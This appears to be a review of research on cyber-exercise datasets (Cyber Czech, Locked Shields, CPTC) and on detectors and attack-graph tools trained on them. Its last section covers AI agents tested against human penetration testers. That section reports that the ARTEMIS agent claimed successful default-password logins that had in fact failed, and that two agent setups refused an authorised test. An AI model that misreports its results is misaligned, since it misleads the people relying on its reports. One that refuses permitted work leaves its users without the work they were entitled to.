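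Two other studies tried to detect which machines depend on each other, as a web server may depend on a database. This matters for defense because a team that disconnects one machine may disable others. In *Identification of Device Dependencies Using Link Prediction*, Sadlek, Husák and Čeleda (2024) trained a classifier on the flows from each of the six networks, excluding the attackers' machines. It scored between 0.61 and 0.68 by area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Dusil and colleagues raised this to between 0.82 and 0.92 with a faster program and more features.

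Sadlek and colleagues also counted the pairs of machines that communicated repeatedly in the same way, and found between 300 and 444 in each of five networks and 143 in the sixth. The networks were identical at the start, so the differences must come from what people did with them. An analyst who compares response times late in the exercise is therefore comparing teams that defend different networks.

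The program by Dusil and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.97 on traffic from the university's own campus, but its scores on the exercise networks ranged from 0.23 to 0.71. Part of this gap arose because the exercise offered far fewer dependencies to learn from. The gap still suggests that results may not carry over between the exercise and a large working network, although Tovarňák and colleagues consider their data equal to those from real company networks.

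Studies of team performance come closer to measuring response. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2017) describes a May 2017 exercise at Masaryk University with the same format and size, 20 professionals in five teams. Each team received an interactive timeline of its score immediately afterwards. Teams started with 100,000 points and lost between 5,000 and 12,000 to successful attacks, so the same scenario produced quite different results. Four of the five teams lost more points for unavailable services than for attacks. As at West Point, such scoring may discourage a team from taking a compromised server offline, and any hesitation would add to its response time.

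The timeline did not reliably show when attacks began. One participant complained that some attacks had happened much earlier than it showed, and the researchers confirmed that the red team had entered penalties by hand, with some delay. Any response time calculated from the scores alone would be unreliable for the same reason.

The timeline also let participants mark whether they had recognized each attack, which logs can't show. Only seven people used the feature. They gave 26 answers about attacks, too few to estimate how many attacks went unnoticed, and half of those answers came from the team that finished last. Organizers could solve much of the problem with little extra work by making these questions compulsory.

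According to the same paper, two earlier studies combined several kinds of evidence. Granåsen and Andersson analyzed system logs, observers' reports and surveys from Baltic Cyber Shield, a multinational exercise in 2010, and found that the combination gave valuable insight into the course of events. Henshel and colleagues used surveys and intrusion detection logs from the 2015 Cyber Shield exercise, and analyzing them by hand took a great deal of work.

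*Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) proposes automating the measurement with a "Responsiveness Score", the interval between the start of an attack according to the red team's report and its start according to the blue team's report. This is easy to calculate but may not measure speed, since a team that discovers a break-in two hours late and then dates it correctly from its logs would have an interval of zero. The score measures detection only if teams report when they noticed the attack. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) lists detection latency among its criteria for judging blue teams, along with the accuracy of their alerts and the effectiveness of their response. Judging these separately is sensible because a team can react quickly to the wrong thing.

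### Consent and privacy

All 20 participants gave informed consent to the collection and publication of the data. They played roles in a fictional organization, for which the organizers made up all the names and documents. Tovarňák and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains no personally identifiable data, and they published it without anonymizing it.

Response times are much easier to measure as a result. To measure them, a researcher follows an address from the flows to the network plan and then to a server's logs, and reads account names and web requests. Anonymization tends to damage these details.

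The data still pose some privacy risk to participants. The teams could reach the real Internet from the exercise network, and the gateway recorded that traffic too, so the flows may show which websites a participant visited. Invented names also offer little protection from people who know who was on which team. Each team had only four members, and many participants presumably defended networks for a living. An employer who knew an employee's team number could use the public logs to look up how long that team took to respond to an attack.

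## Intrusion detectors trained on Locked Shields traffic

NATO's Locked Shields exercise is far larger than Cyber Czech, and researchers have used its traffic mainly to train software that detects attacks. Several of these detectors come within 1% of a perfect score on traffic from the year they were trained on. When a master's student tested two of them on the following year's traffic, both scored 18%.

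The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn has held Locked Shields every year since 2010. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day exercise in which blue teams defend the fictional country of Berylia against a red team that represents a hostile state. Each blue team maintains more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including industrial control systems and 5G equipment. The organizers score the teams on stopping attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services running.

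A final rehearsal, the Partners' Run, precedes the main event and puts participants under much the same pressure. According to Dynatrace, a software company, the run in March 2026 was the largest so far, with 16 blue teams. The two public recordings come from the rehearsals of 2023 and 2024.

### Finding command-and-control connections

Malware on a compromised machine usually contacts a server run by the attackers to collect instructions. Känzig and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning-based Detection of C&C Channels*, trained a classifier to recognize these command-and-control connections. They intended it for emergency teams who lose time working out the layout of an unfamiliar network before they can look for the intruder. Infected machines behave in much the same way everywhere, even though harmless traffic differs between networks, so a classifier trained on past attacks might detect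 new ones on a network that was not in its training data.

Känzig and colleagues used a random forest, the method that best identified attackers in the DEF CON traffic. Their data were private recordings that one participating team made in 2017 and 2018. The classifier reached 99% precision and over 90% recall, and in 2018 it would have led the team to 10 of the 12 command-and-control servers within the first hours.

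Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious flows that it catches. Let TP (true positives) be the malicious flows it flags, FP (false positives) the benign flows it flags, and FN (false negatives) the malicious flows it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. If a tenth of the traffic is malicious, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 score of 0.18.

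The 2019 classifier had an F1 score of 0.984. At 99% precision, that implies recall of about 98%, so the lower figure of "over 90%" probably also covers harder tests.

### The 2023 recording and its labels

Other researchers could not check this result without the data. In *LSPR23*, Dijk, Halisdemir and colleagues (2024) published a labelled recording of the 2023 Partners' Run, with about 16 million network flows, of which 1.6 million are labelled malicious. They also repeated the 2019 experiment on the new data and obtained an F1 score of 0.997. They appear to have trained the classifier afresh, so their result confirms that the method works but does not show whether a detector trained on one year's traffic works on another year's.

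*Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Leoste, 2025), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, gives many details of the dataset. The recording covers one blue-team network, which the researchers set up to collect data. Each flow has 101 columns, including its size, timing, protocol and any alerts from Suricata. A separate table lists the red team's documented attacks, with the goal, method, tools, target and time of each. Another table shows when services failed and recovered.

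The labels come from the organizers' knowledge of the red team, which avoids the circularity of labels based on IDS alerts. Software converts the captured packets into flows and labels a flow malicious if either of its addresses is on a list of addresses in the red team's infrastructure, and benign otherwise. Identifiers link the flows to entries in the table of attacks from the exercise's central logging platform.

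Suppose an attacker at a red-team address breaks into a web server, which then contacts the attacker's control server. Both flows are labelled malicious. The attacker then uses the web server to log in to a mail server on the same network. Both servers have blue-team addresses, so this third flow is labelled benign. As Leoste points out, a detector trained on these labels may learn to ignore such "stepping-stone" attacks. A test that uses the same labels would count ignoring them as correct.

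The rule can also label harmless traffic as malicious, such as when a red-team member opens the blue team's home page. As with the sensor on the attackers' line at West Point, the label identifies the sender rather than the act. The table of documented attacks is more informative because it describes what the red team was trying to do, but it does not determine the label.

Labels in earlier Locked Shields data were incomplete too. Klein, van der Mei and colleagues applied machine learning to a partly labelled recording from 2017 and had a security expert review the results. Of 500 anomalies the software detected, 50 were previously unknown intrusions. A test based on the original labels would have counted all 50 as false alarms.

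### The 2024 recording

Dijk and colleagues published the second dataset, *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)*, in March 2025, partly to help develop software that could replace a whole blue team.

| | LSPR23 | LSPR24 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two days | 31.6 hours |
| Network flows | 16.3 million | 20.2 million |
| Flows labelled malicious | 1.64 million (10%) | 520,000 (2.6%) |
| Stepping-stone attacks | Labelled benign | Labelled malicious |
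| Other records | Table of attacks, service availability, Suricata alerts | Attack narratives, host logs, Suricata and Zeek output |

The 2024 traffic contains roughly 13,000 addresses, 372 of which are linked to the red team. Dijk and colleagues (2025) report that better labelling of internal traffic now identifies stepping-stone attacks, but they don't explain how the labelling works. The attack narratives may be the most useful addition for studying the attackers rather than training a detector. A researcher can use them to look up what the red team was attempting at a given time, then examine the flows and the host logs, which have over six million entries.

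The researchers captured more than 400 GB of traffic, but the released files total 8.0 GB. The release almost certainly leaves out the packets, which contain the text of the exploits.

### Two detectors on the 2023 traffic

Leoste used LSPR23 to compare a random forest with a convolutional neural network, which is more complex and takes far longer to train. Leoste trained each model ten times on a random 80% of the flows and tested it on the remaining 20%. The average F1 score was 0.998 for the forest and 0.999 for the network. Each test set held about 328,000 malicious flows. On average, the forest missed about 1,570 of them and raised 11 false alarms, while the network missed about 580 and raised 285 false alarms.

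Suricata, with its standard rules, scored only 0.53 on the same recording. Leoste takes this gap as evidence that the task is hard and that the trained models learned something subtle. But the comparison favors the models, which were trained on four fifths of this red team's traffic. Suricata had only general rules, with gaps for tools such as Cobalt Strike, which the 2024 release addresses. The labels also count every red-team flow as malicious, including flows that contain nothing for a rule to match. The 2023 attacks may have been easy to recognize for any program trained on examples of them.

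The random split makes this more likely. An infected workstation that contacts its control server every 30 seconds produces 2,880 nearly identical flows a day. A random split puts about 2,300 of them in the training data and 580 in the test data, so the detector only has to match the test flows to near-copies from training. Leoste knew of this risk and considered two alternatives. Training on the first day and testing on the second would have left the models with few attacks to learn from, because most came on the second day. Splitting by machine was impractical because many machines had several addresses and their roles changed.

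Leoste argues that the size of the dataset reduces the risk of bias, but size does little about this problem, because a longer recording also contains more repetitions of the same connections.

Some columns may also reveal the label. Leoste removed the IP addresses, timestamps and network segment names, which a model could memorize, but kept the port numbers. If a red team runs its control servers on an unusual port, a model can recognize it by the port alone. Leoste also kept two flags that record whether each end of a flow was outside the network. If the red team's infrastructure was all outside, as seems likely, no internal flow in LSPR23 has a malicious label. A detector could then classify all internal traffic as benign from these flags alone.

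A detector might also learn to tell the exercise's scoring software from the red team's software, which would be of little use on an office network. Some of the benign traffic consists of the scoring software's uptime checks, which Leoste describes as clearly distinguishable by address and behavior. The red team plans its operations in advance so that every blue team faces a similar challenge, and it probably reuses many of its tools. Retraining the models without the ports and flags would show how much they rely on them.

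### When one flow in 10,000 is malicious

A detector that has learned to recognize attacks can still be useless on a network where attacks are rare. In Goldschmidt and Chudá's example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. The table applies these rates to a million flows.

| Share of flows that are malicious | Malicious flows | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
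|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10, as in LSPR23 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, with 99% recall. Its F1 score still falls from 0.95 to 0.02, because benign flows now outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate makes most alarms false. On a network as busy as the one in LSPR24, a 1% error rate would mean over 6,000 false alarms an hour.

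An F1 score therefore depends on the mix of traffic as well as the detector. Of Leoste's two models, the neural network has the higher F1 score on LSPR23, where a tenth of the flows are malicious. If both models kept their error rates on a network where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, the forest's precision would still be about 96%, but the neural network's would drop to about 51%. The forest raised 11 false alarms in the original test and the neural network raised 285. That difference mattered little there, but it would be the most important one on a network with so few malicious flows.

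### Trained on one year, tested on another

Those calculations assume that error rates stay the same on a new network. Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, tested this assumption on Locked Shields traffic from 2017 and 2018. They labelled a flow malicious if it involved an outside machine known to be infected. This rule also misses attacks relayed through machines inside the network. They trained a classifier based on decision trees on samples of a million flows, half of them malicious.

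| Trained on | Tested on | Malicious flows missed | Benign flows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.9% | 5% |

The classifiers still detected over 99% of the malicious flows from the other year, which supports the idea that attack traffic looks similar across networks. But their false alarms doubled in one case and rose about sixfold in the other. The overall score of the classifier trained on 2018 data fell only from 0.996 to 0.971 because the samples contained equal numbers of malicious and benign flows. If one flow in ten had been malicious, its precision would have fallen from about 93% to 69%.

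A classifier trained on traffic from both years did almost as well on each year as one trained on that year alone. This helps defenders only if they already have labelled traffic from the current network, which they rarely do when an attack begins.

Leoste's test on the 2024 traffic went much worse.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, 2023 traffic | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| F1 score, 2024 traffic | 0.18 | 0.18 |
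| Precision, 2024 traffic | 39% | 12% |
| Recall, 2024 traffic | 12% | 35% |

The forest found 50,708 of 420,419 malicious flows. The neural network found nearly three times as many but raised about a million false alarms. As with the West Point data, overall accuracy is a misleading measure of detection. The forest's accuracy was 97.25%, but labeling every flow benign would have scored 97.43%.

Leoste also tested versions of both models that ignored the gaps between packets. According to the thesis, *Towards Generalizing Machine Learning Models to Detect Command and Control Attack Traffic* (Gehri, Meier and colleagues, 2023) had warned that such timing features can mislead a detector when the network changes, as the Locked Shields network does every year. But without them, the neural network's F1 score fell to 0.14 and the forest's fell to 0.02, below the 0.05 that a detector would get by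 flagging everything.

The smaller share of malicious flows in 2024 explains almost none of this decline. If the forest had kept its 2023 error rates, its precision on the 2024 mix of flows would still have exceeded 99.9%. Leoste attributes the decline to new attacks and a changed network, which are very likely part of the reason.

The labels may also explain part of the lower recall. The models were trained on 2023 data that labeled stepping-stone attacks as benign, but in the 2024 data they are labeled as malicious. Leoste also filled in missing numbers with typical values in the 2023 data but deleted the affected rows from the 2024 data, which removed about a fifth of the malicious flows. If the models had been especially good at recognizing those flows, deleting them would have lowered their recall.

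A researcher could separate some of these effects by labelling the 2024 traffic with the 2023 rule, which needs only the red team's addresses, and retesting the same models. Until someone does, the fall from 0.998 to 0.18 is a poor measure of how quickly attack traffic changes, though it is still good evidence against relying on a score from a random split.

An intruder may also change the traffic deliberately. Känzig and colleagues tuned their classifier to resist attempts to disguise control connections as normal traffic, and found it highly resilient. Leoste cites later work by Merkli and colleagues, in which small, well-chosen changes to a flow's features misled such classifiers.

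All these tests used traffic from other years of the same exercise, so they don't show how the detectors would perform on a company's network, where the benign traffic would differ far more from the training data.

### How realistic the traffic is

Dijk and colleagues (2024) attribute the quality of LSPR23 to the realistic behavior of attackers and defenders, the sophistication of the attacks, and the organizers' documentation of what the attackers do. Their 2025 paper adds the variety of hardware, software and user behavior. The case for LSPR23 over data from a scripted test network is fairly strong, because red-team members can change their approach during the exercise and some of their attacks depend on tricking the people who play ordinary users into opening infected files. The 2023 network also included a satellite link and a central bank's payment system.

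The share of malicious traffic is much less realistic. A tenth of the LSPR23 flows are malicious, which Leoste counts as an advantage. It does help with training, because a model needs many examples of attacks, but it is misleading for estimating how many false alarms a detector would raise in real use.

The attackers also work unusually fast. Dijk and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that real attacks are subtler and draw on a wider range of strategies. Successful intrusions often go unnoticed for several months, according to the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus' *Ist die Schweizer Armee für Cyber-Angriffe gewappnet?* A red team with two days to attack has little reason to stay quiet, so a detector trained on its traffic may miss an intruder who stays quiet for longer.

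The claim about realistic defenders is harder to judge. Leoste writes that the recorded network belonged to a "special virtual blue team" that the researchers deployed to gather data. If nobody defended it as actively as the other teams defended theirs, the attackers would seldom have had to react to a blocked address or a repaired server, and the recording would show their plan better than their response to resistance.

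Blue teams at Locked Shields take over networks that the attackers have already compromised. Infected machines can therefore start contacting the attackers' servers early in the recording, which makes the recordings well suited to research on command-and-control traffic but a poor source for estimating how long attackers need to break in.

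## Attackers' steps in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition data

In the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC), teams of students try to break into a fictitious company's network. Usually nobody defends it, so CPTC is not a full attack-defense competition, and its recordings can't show how intruders react when a defender blocks an address or repairs a server.

The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition data still come closer than any other public record to showing several human teams attacking the same targets. Every team gets its own identical copy of the network and can't reach the others' copies, so teams can't capture and replay each other's exploits as teams did at DEF CON. The organizers also log activity on the attackers' machines, including many of the commands students type.

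According to CPTC, teams act as a consulting firm and do not search for flags. They look for as many vulnerabilities as they can and write a report for the client. A team therefore has reason to move on once it has proved that a vulnerability is real, whereas a DEF CON team would exploit it again in every round.

### What the organizers released

*A Cybersecurity Dataset Derived from the National Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Pelletier, Munaiah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the data from the 2018 final. The organizers released a much larger set from 2019. The figures below come mainly from *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022).

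| | 2018 final | 2019 final |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious company | Wheelz, a ride-sharing service | DinoBank, a bank |
| Teams in the data | 6 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Machines in each copy of the network | 46 | 41 |
| Log events | 525,946,388 | 4,064,901,189 |
| Playing time | About 10 hours | 13 hours over two days |

Meyers and colleagues put the 2018 logs at 119 GB, while Hurricane Labs' *Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* reports that the company collected over 300 GB that year. The difference may be partly because three teams did not consent to research use of their data. For 2019, Kopchak's *CPTC Review Part 4* reports more than 9 TB of raw data from the final and about 4 TB from the regional events.

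The 2019 release includes commands typed on Linux and Windows machines, Windows event logs, lists of running programs recorded at regular intervals, and alerts from the Suricata intrusion detection system. It has records of network connections but no full packet captures. Hurricane Labs' *How to Use the 2019 CPTC Security Dataset in Splunk* (2020) explains how to load the files into Splunk, a commercial program for searching logs. Anyone who credits the competition may use the files. The release also covers six regional events with up to ten teams each, which could make the sample of attackers several times larger.

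### One team's steps, reconstructed by hand

In *Characterizing Attacker Behavior in a Cybersecurity Penetration Testing Competition*, Munaiah, Rahman and colleagues used the 2018 logs to work out how one team had broken in. They described the team's steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods drawn from reports of real intrusions. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. For example, scanning a server for open ports is the technique "network service scanning", which serves the tactic "discovery". At the time, the catalogue had 11 tactics and 223 techniques.

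The organizers built 74 known vulnerabilities into the network, and the teams found 29 of them. Munaiah and colleagues studied the seven that Team 1 found. For each, they started with the machine that had the vulnerability, looked for the first successful attack on it, and then worked backwards through the attacker's logs.

One of the seven was a database on the company's chat server that anyone could open remotely without a password. That server alone produced 888,220 log events. A Suricata alert at 11:15:41 identified the attacking machine. A list of programs running on that machine at 11:13:06 included a command that had been connected to the database for 27 seconds. Earlier records showed which scanning tools the team had used to find the server and its open port.

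The researchers believe this session caused the alert. If so, the attacker connected about three minutes before the alert. Suricata may have reacted to something later in the session, or the recorded times may be slightly off, since Splunk stamps each event with the time it was indexed. A three-minute error hardly matters over a ten-hour contest, but it could reverse the order of two steps taken close together.

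The researchers collected 47 events, three of them only for context. Two researchers independently assigned a tactic and a technique to each of the other 44. They disagreed on the tactic for 16 events and on the technique for 19. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for tactics and 0.44 for techniques. Many disagreements arose because a researcher had judged an event in isolation. A login with a valid account looks like a first entry into the network, but if the attacker had just stolen the password from another machine, it is "lateral movement" from one machine to the next.

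Team 1's longest chain began at the open database. From there the team reached the chat history, where employees had written passwords. With a stolen account and an unprotected programming interface, it could make itself an administrator of the company's user accounts. A blank administrator password was another way to get this access. Administrator access led to a backup file that contained another employee's credentials.

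The study gives the order of these steps but not how long each took, and it covers only one team. Because it starts from known successes, it leaves out failed attempts and dead ends, which may take up most of an attacker's time.

### Order and duration in the 2019 final

Meyers and colleagues extended the method to all ten teams in the 2019 final. The teams' reports described 98 discoveries of 37 different vulnerabilities, and the researchers could build a complete timeline for 45 of the 98.

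In one of these timelines, Team 1 scanned part of the bank's network at 8:44 p.m., an hour and 44 minutes into the contest. At 9:13 it logged in to a database with the default password, and by 9:18 it was running its own code on the server. The study counts the first step after scanning as the discovery of a flaw, and the time from that step to the last one as the length of the attack. By these definitions, Team 1 took 133 minutes to discover the flaw and five minutes to exploit it.

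Only two classes of vulnerability had enough complete timelines to compare: improper resource control, such as default passwords and leaked information, and improper access control, such as passwords stored as plain text and missing permission checks.

| | Resource control | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| Complete timelines | 24 | 13 |
| Mean time from start of contest to discovery | 517 minutes | 596 minutes |
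| Mean time from discovery to last step | 11 minutes | 279 minutes |

Meyers and colleagues conclude that attackers find and exploit the first class faster. The averages are poor evidence for this because they include the 11-hour overnight break. Teams had access from 7 to 10 p.m. on Friday and from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on Saturday, so 517 minutes after the start was 3:37 a.m., during the break. The teams made 43 of the 45 discoveries in the first six hours of play, so neither average could exceed 425 minutes if the break were excluded. The difference between the two classes may largely reflect how many discoveries in each came on Friday.

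The break may also have inflated the durations. The 13 access-control attacks lasted about 3,630 minutes in total, and the 660-minute break would account for 3,300 of those if five attacks began on Friday and ended on Saturday. Because the researchers published their timelines, an analyst could subtract the break from every interval that spans it and recalculate both measures. However, students may have planned during the night, as teams do at DEF CON.

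The missing timelines are another source of bias. The logs showed when a team was running Metasploit, a popular toolkit of ready-made exploits, but not the commands the team typed into it. Attacks made with Metasploit are therefore probably underrepresented. The organizers began logging those commands in 2020.

Teams used tactics in a fairly consistent order. In the first three hours, they mostly explored the network, collected information and moved between machines. In the next three, they explored less and did more preparation, such as writing short scripts. They made only two of the 45 discoveries in the last seven hours. Part of this pattern comes from the coding rules, because a scan also counted as "collection" if the team saved the results to a file.

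The researchers also trained classifiers to assign the ATT&CK labels. Classifiers trained on the 2018 events and tested on the 2019 events had F1 scores of at most 0.28 for tactics. When the researchers pooled both years and tested each event with a model trained on all the others, the best score was 0.89. The pooled test has the same weakness as the random splits of Locked Shields traffic. Two log entries often record the same step, such as a typed command and the program it started, so a model tested on one entry has often been trained on the other.

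### From alerts to attack graphs

Few organizations log an intruder's own machine, but many have IDS alerts. The program in *SAGE* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2021) reconstructs attackers' steps from alerts alone. It produces attack graphs, which are diagrams of the routes by which attackers reach a goal. Experts usually draw such graphs from a list of a network's weaknesses to show what an attacker could do, whereas SAGE's graphs show what attackers appear to have done. *Alert-driven Attack Graph Generation using S-PDFA*, by Nadeem, Verwer and colleagues, describes the full method.

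The invented alerts below all concern one student's machine and one web server.

| Time | Alerts | Attack stage | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 400 for port scanning | Service discovery | Low |
| 10:20 | 30 for a vulnerability scanner | Vulnerability discovery | Low |
| 10:35 | 4 for an injected command | Arbitrary code execution | Medium |
| 10:45 | 2 for a password file in a reply | Data exfiltration | High |
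| 12:15 | 6 for a vulnerability scanner | Vulnerability discovery | Low |
| 12:20 | 1 for a password file in a reply | Data exfiltration | High |

SAGE first deletes alerts that repeat an identical alert within a second. It then looks up each alert's description in a table of 21 attack stages based on ATT&CK, and uses the port number to identify the service under attack.

Next, SAGE groups the alerts into episodes, each of which should correspond to one action by the attacker. For each stage, it counts the alerts in successive 150-second windows. An episode starts when the count rises and ends when it falls. SAGE counts each stage separately so that hundreds of scanning alerts don't obscure two alerts for a theft. The example has six episodes.

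SAGE sorts the episodes for each pair of attacker and victim by time. When a low-severity episode follows a high-severity one, SAGE counts it as the start of a new attempt. Here it would split the sequence before 12:15, giving one attempt with four steps and another with two.

SAGE then learns an automaton from all the teams' attempts. An automaton is a network of numbered states connected by arrows with probabilities. SAGE reads each attempt from the last step to the first because the serious steps are rare and usually come at the end. Each distinct sequence has its own branch at first, and SAGE merges branches unless there is enough evidence that they differ.

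The state number shows the context of a step. In the example, each theft is the last step of its attempt, so both get the same number. The two vulnerability scans may get different numbers, because one led to code execution and the other directly to a theft. A method that used only the alert type would treat the two scans as identical.

Finally, SAGE draws one graph for each victim and objective, where an objective is a high-severity stage on a particular service. The graph for data theft from this web server would have one path of four steps and one of two, with times on the arrows. If other teams had stolen data from their own copies of the server, their paths would appear on the same graph in other colors.

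For the six teams of 2018, the totals at each stage were as follows.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Raw alerts | 330,270 |
| Alerts after deleting repeats | 71,126 |
| Episodes | 3,943 |
| Separate attempts | 536 |
| Attack graphs | 93 |

The reduction is useful to an analyst, but the 93 graphs cover only some of the 330,270 alerts. Deleting repeats removes 78% of the alerts, and the graphs represent roughly 47,000 in total, or about 500 each on average. Attempts that never reached a high-severity stage appear in no graph, so the graphs, like the timelines built by hand, mostly leave out failed attempts.

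The attackers' steps differed greatly between teams. Of the 70 distinct high-severity states SAGE found in the data, Team 5 reached 28 and Team 2 reached three. Two teams attacked a pair of login servers with the same steps at the same times, which Nadeem and colleagues attribute to scripts. Seventeen objectives were each reached by only one team, and the researchers suggest using the paths to such objectives as fingerprints to identify an attacker.

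### Whether later attempts are shorter

The best-known result from SAGE is that attackers took a shorter path in 84.5% of their later attempts on the same objective. Nadeem and colleagues attribute this to attackers skipping the trial and error once they know how to exploit a target. This is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two papers describe the comparison differently. The 2021 paper compares later attempts with the first one. If path lengths were random, about half of the later attempts would be shorter than the first, so 84.5% would be a striking result. The longer paper counts a later path if it is shorter than "an earlier attempt". By that rule, when an attacker makes many attempts, most of the later ones will count by chance. Ignoring ties, the kth attempt is shorter than at least one earlier attempt with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for the second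 attempt and 90% for the tenth. Team 1 found 14 different paths to one of its objectives, and over 14 attempts the average probability for the later ones is 83%.

SAGE's method of separating attempts also tends to make later paths shorter, even if the attacker learned nothing about how to carry out the theft itself. The first attempt includes all the exploration before the first theft, while the second starts only after that theft.

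One exception comes from a 2018 event of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, whose alerts Nadeem and colleagues also analyzed with SAGE. One attacking machine reached a denial-of-service objective in two steps, then took three steps to reach it again half an hour later.

### Predicting the next step

If attackers follow regular sequences, their past steps should help predict the next one. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (Băbălău and Nadeem, 2024) tested this on the 2018 alerts by running SAGE's automaton forwards. A prediction counted as correct if the program ranked the true attack stage in its top three.

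The best version was right for 88% of low-severity steps, 55% of medium-severity steps and 58% of high-severity steps. It was also right for 68% of sequences unlike any in the training data, but there were only 19 of these. The four figures average 67%.

Băbălău and Nadeem report this as a 57% improvement over three simpler methods, one of which guesses at random. The best of the three, an ordinary automaton that reads sequences forwards, averaged 62%, so the gain over it is five percentage points. The result for low-severity steps is also less impressive because a rule that always picks the most frequent next steps scored 86%. The students' steps were somewhat predictable, at least those that alerts recorded.

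### Steps without alerts

An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may raise no alert. *Cyber-Adversary Behavior Extraction and Comparisons Using IDS Alert Logs* compared CPTC alerts with notes from people who had watched the teams in person. The alerts revealed 63% of all observable actions and four of the five critical actions that led to the exploitation of a machine. Five actions are too few for a reliable rate, but the 63% figure implies that many attack paths reconstructed from alerts have gaps. If alerts missed steps at random, a five-step path would appear complete only about 10% of the time. A later attempt may also look shorter because the attacker has switched to methods that raise fewer alerts.

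Munaiah and colleagues and SAGE both cover Team 1's attack on the chat server, so their accounts can be roughly compared. In SAGE's graph, the team first steals data from that server 5.8 hours into the contest. The timeline Munaiah and colleagues built by hand has the team inside the server's database by 11:15 a.m., which would be hours earlier unless the contest began before 5:30 a.m. Team 1 reported copying a database after it got in, but Munaiah and colleagues found no log event for this. The copying may also have raised no alert, in which case SAGE's graph misses it and shows a later theft.

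The same graph labels the service "remoteware-cl", a remote-access program. SAGE takes such names from a public list of port numbers, and the service was probably the chat application that the teams said they had found there.

Inferring what an attacker wanted is even harder. SAGE treats data exfiltration as a goal, but Meyers and colleagues left that tactic out of their study because the 2019 rules forbade students to take data out of the network. If the same rule applied in 2018, some of the apparent thefts may have been students opening a file to prove that a flaw was real. SAGE also lists denial of service as a goal, but a consultant would seldom want to disable a client's server, and a fast scan might also set off a denial-of-service alert.

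The students had permission to attack and no need to hide, so alerts probably capture more of their steps than they would capture of a careful intruder's. A contest that rewards stealth would be a better test, and *StealthCup* (2025) describes one designed to benchmark intrusion detection systems.

Nadeem and colleagues had no ground truth for the 2018 alerts apart from the attackers' addresses. The wider release from that year contains some ground truth in its lists of programs running on the students' machines. A researcher could look for the command behind each step in a SAGE graph, then count the commands that produced no step.

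## Recorded trials of AI agents alongside human competitors

Since 2025, AI agents have taken part in contests and tests similar to CPTC, usually alongside people. An agent in these trials is a language model connected to tools that let it run a command, read the output and choose the next command. The trials that include people compare them with agents in the same event or on the same challenges, and do not use the released recordings from West Point, DEF CON or the collegiate contests. For most of the trials, only scores and summary statistics are public.

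### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Each participant had four days of access and worked for up to ten hours. They also gave the same targets to six existing agent setups and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents that work in parallel.

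The university had real defenses, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Like the CPTC data, the recordings therefore show little about how attackers react to resistance.

The record of the attackers' side is unusually complete. Each professional's machine saved a video of the screen, all terminal input and output, and the network connections with the programs that opened them. Participants also wrote time-stamped notes on why they were pursuing a target. These records are close to the red-team log that Sangster and colleagues wanted in 2009, though the researchers list no packet captures among the data.

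The participants' notes record decisions that a packet capture would not show. In a published excerpt, one participant started a scan at 00:22:56 and by 00:47:02 was noting an uncertain result from a mail server test. The same participant judged a server holding a directory of accounts "less interesting but still worth investigating later" and never returned to it. ARTEMIS found open access to a directory server and exploited it at once.

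An agent's own log needs more checking than a person's. The agent ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to some machines with default passwords, but the servers had sent it back to the login page. Anyone who used its reports to label the traffic would have marked these failed logins as break-ins.

The times are difficult to compare. The published chart shows when participants submitted their valid findings, some time after making them, and ARTEMIS tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The professional who came first had studied the network from outside before receiving an attack machine. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers counted ten of them, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes. A timing study would have to treat an agent that stops on its own differently from a team that is still trying when a contest ends.

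The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted. The professionals had between three and 13 each. Three of the existing setups found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

The code for ARTEMIS is public, and the paper lists every finding with its severity. The recordings are on access-controlled servers, and the researchers will delete them after a retention period. Anyone who wants to compare a newer agent with these ten people in detail would need to get access before then.

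### Agents on both sides

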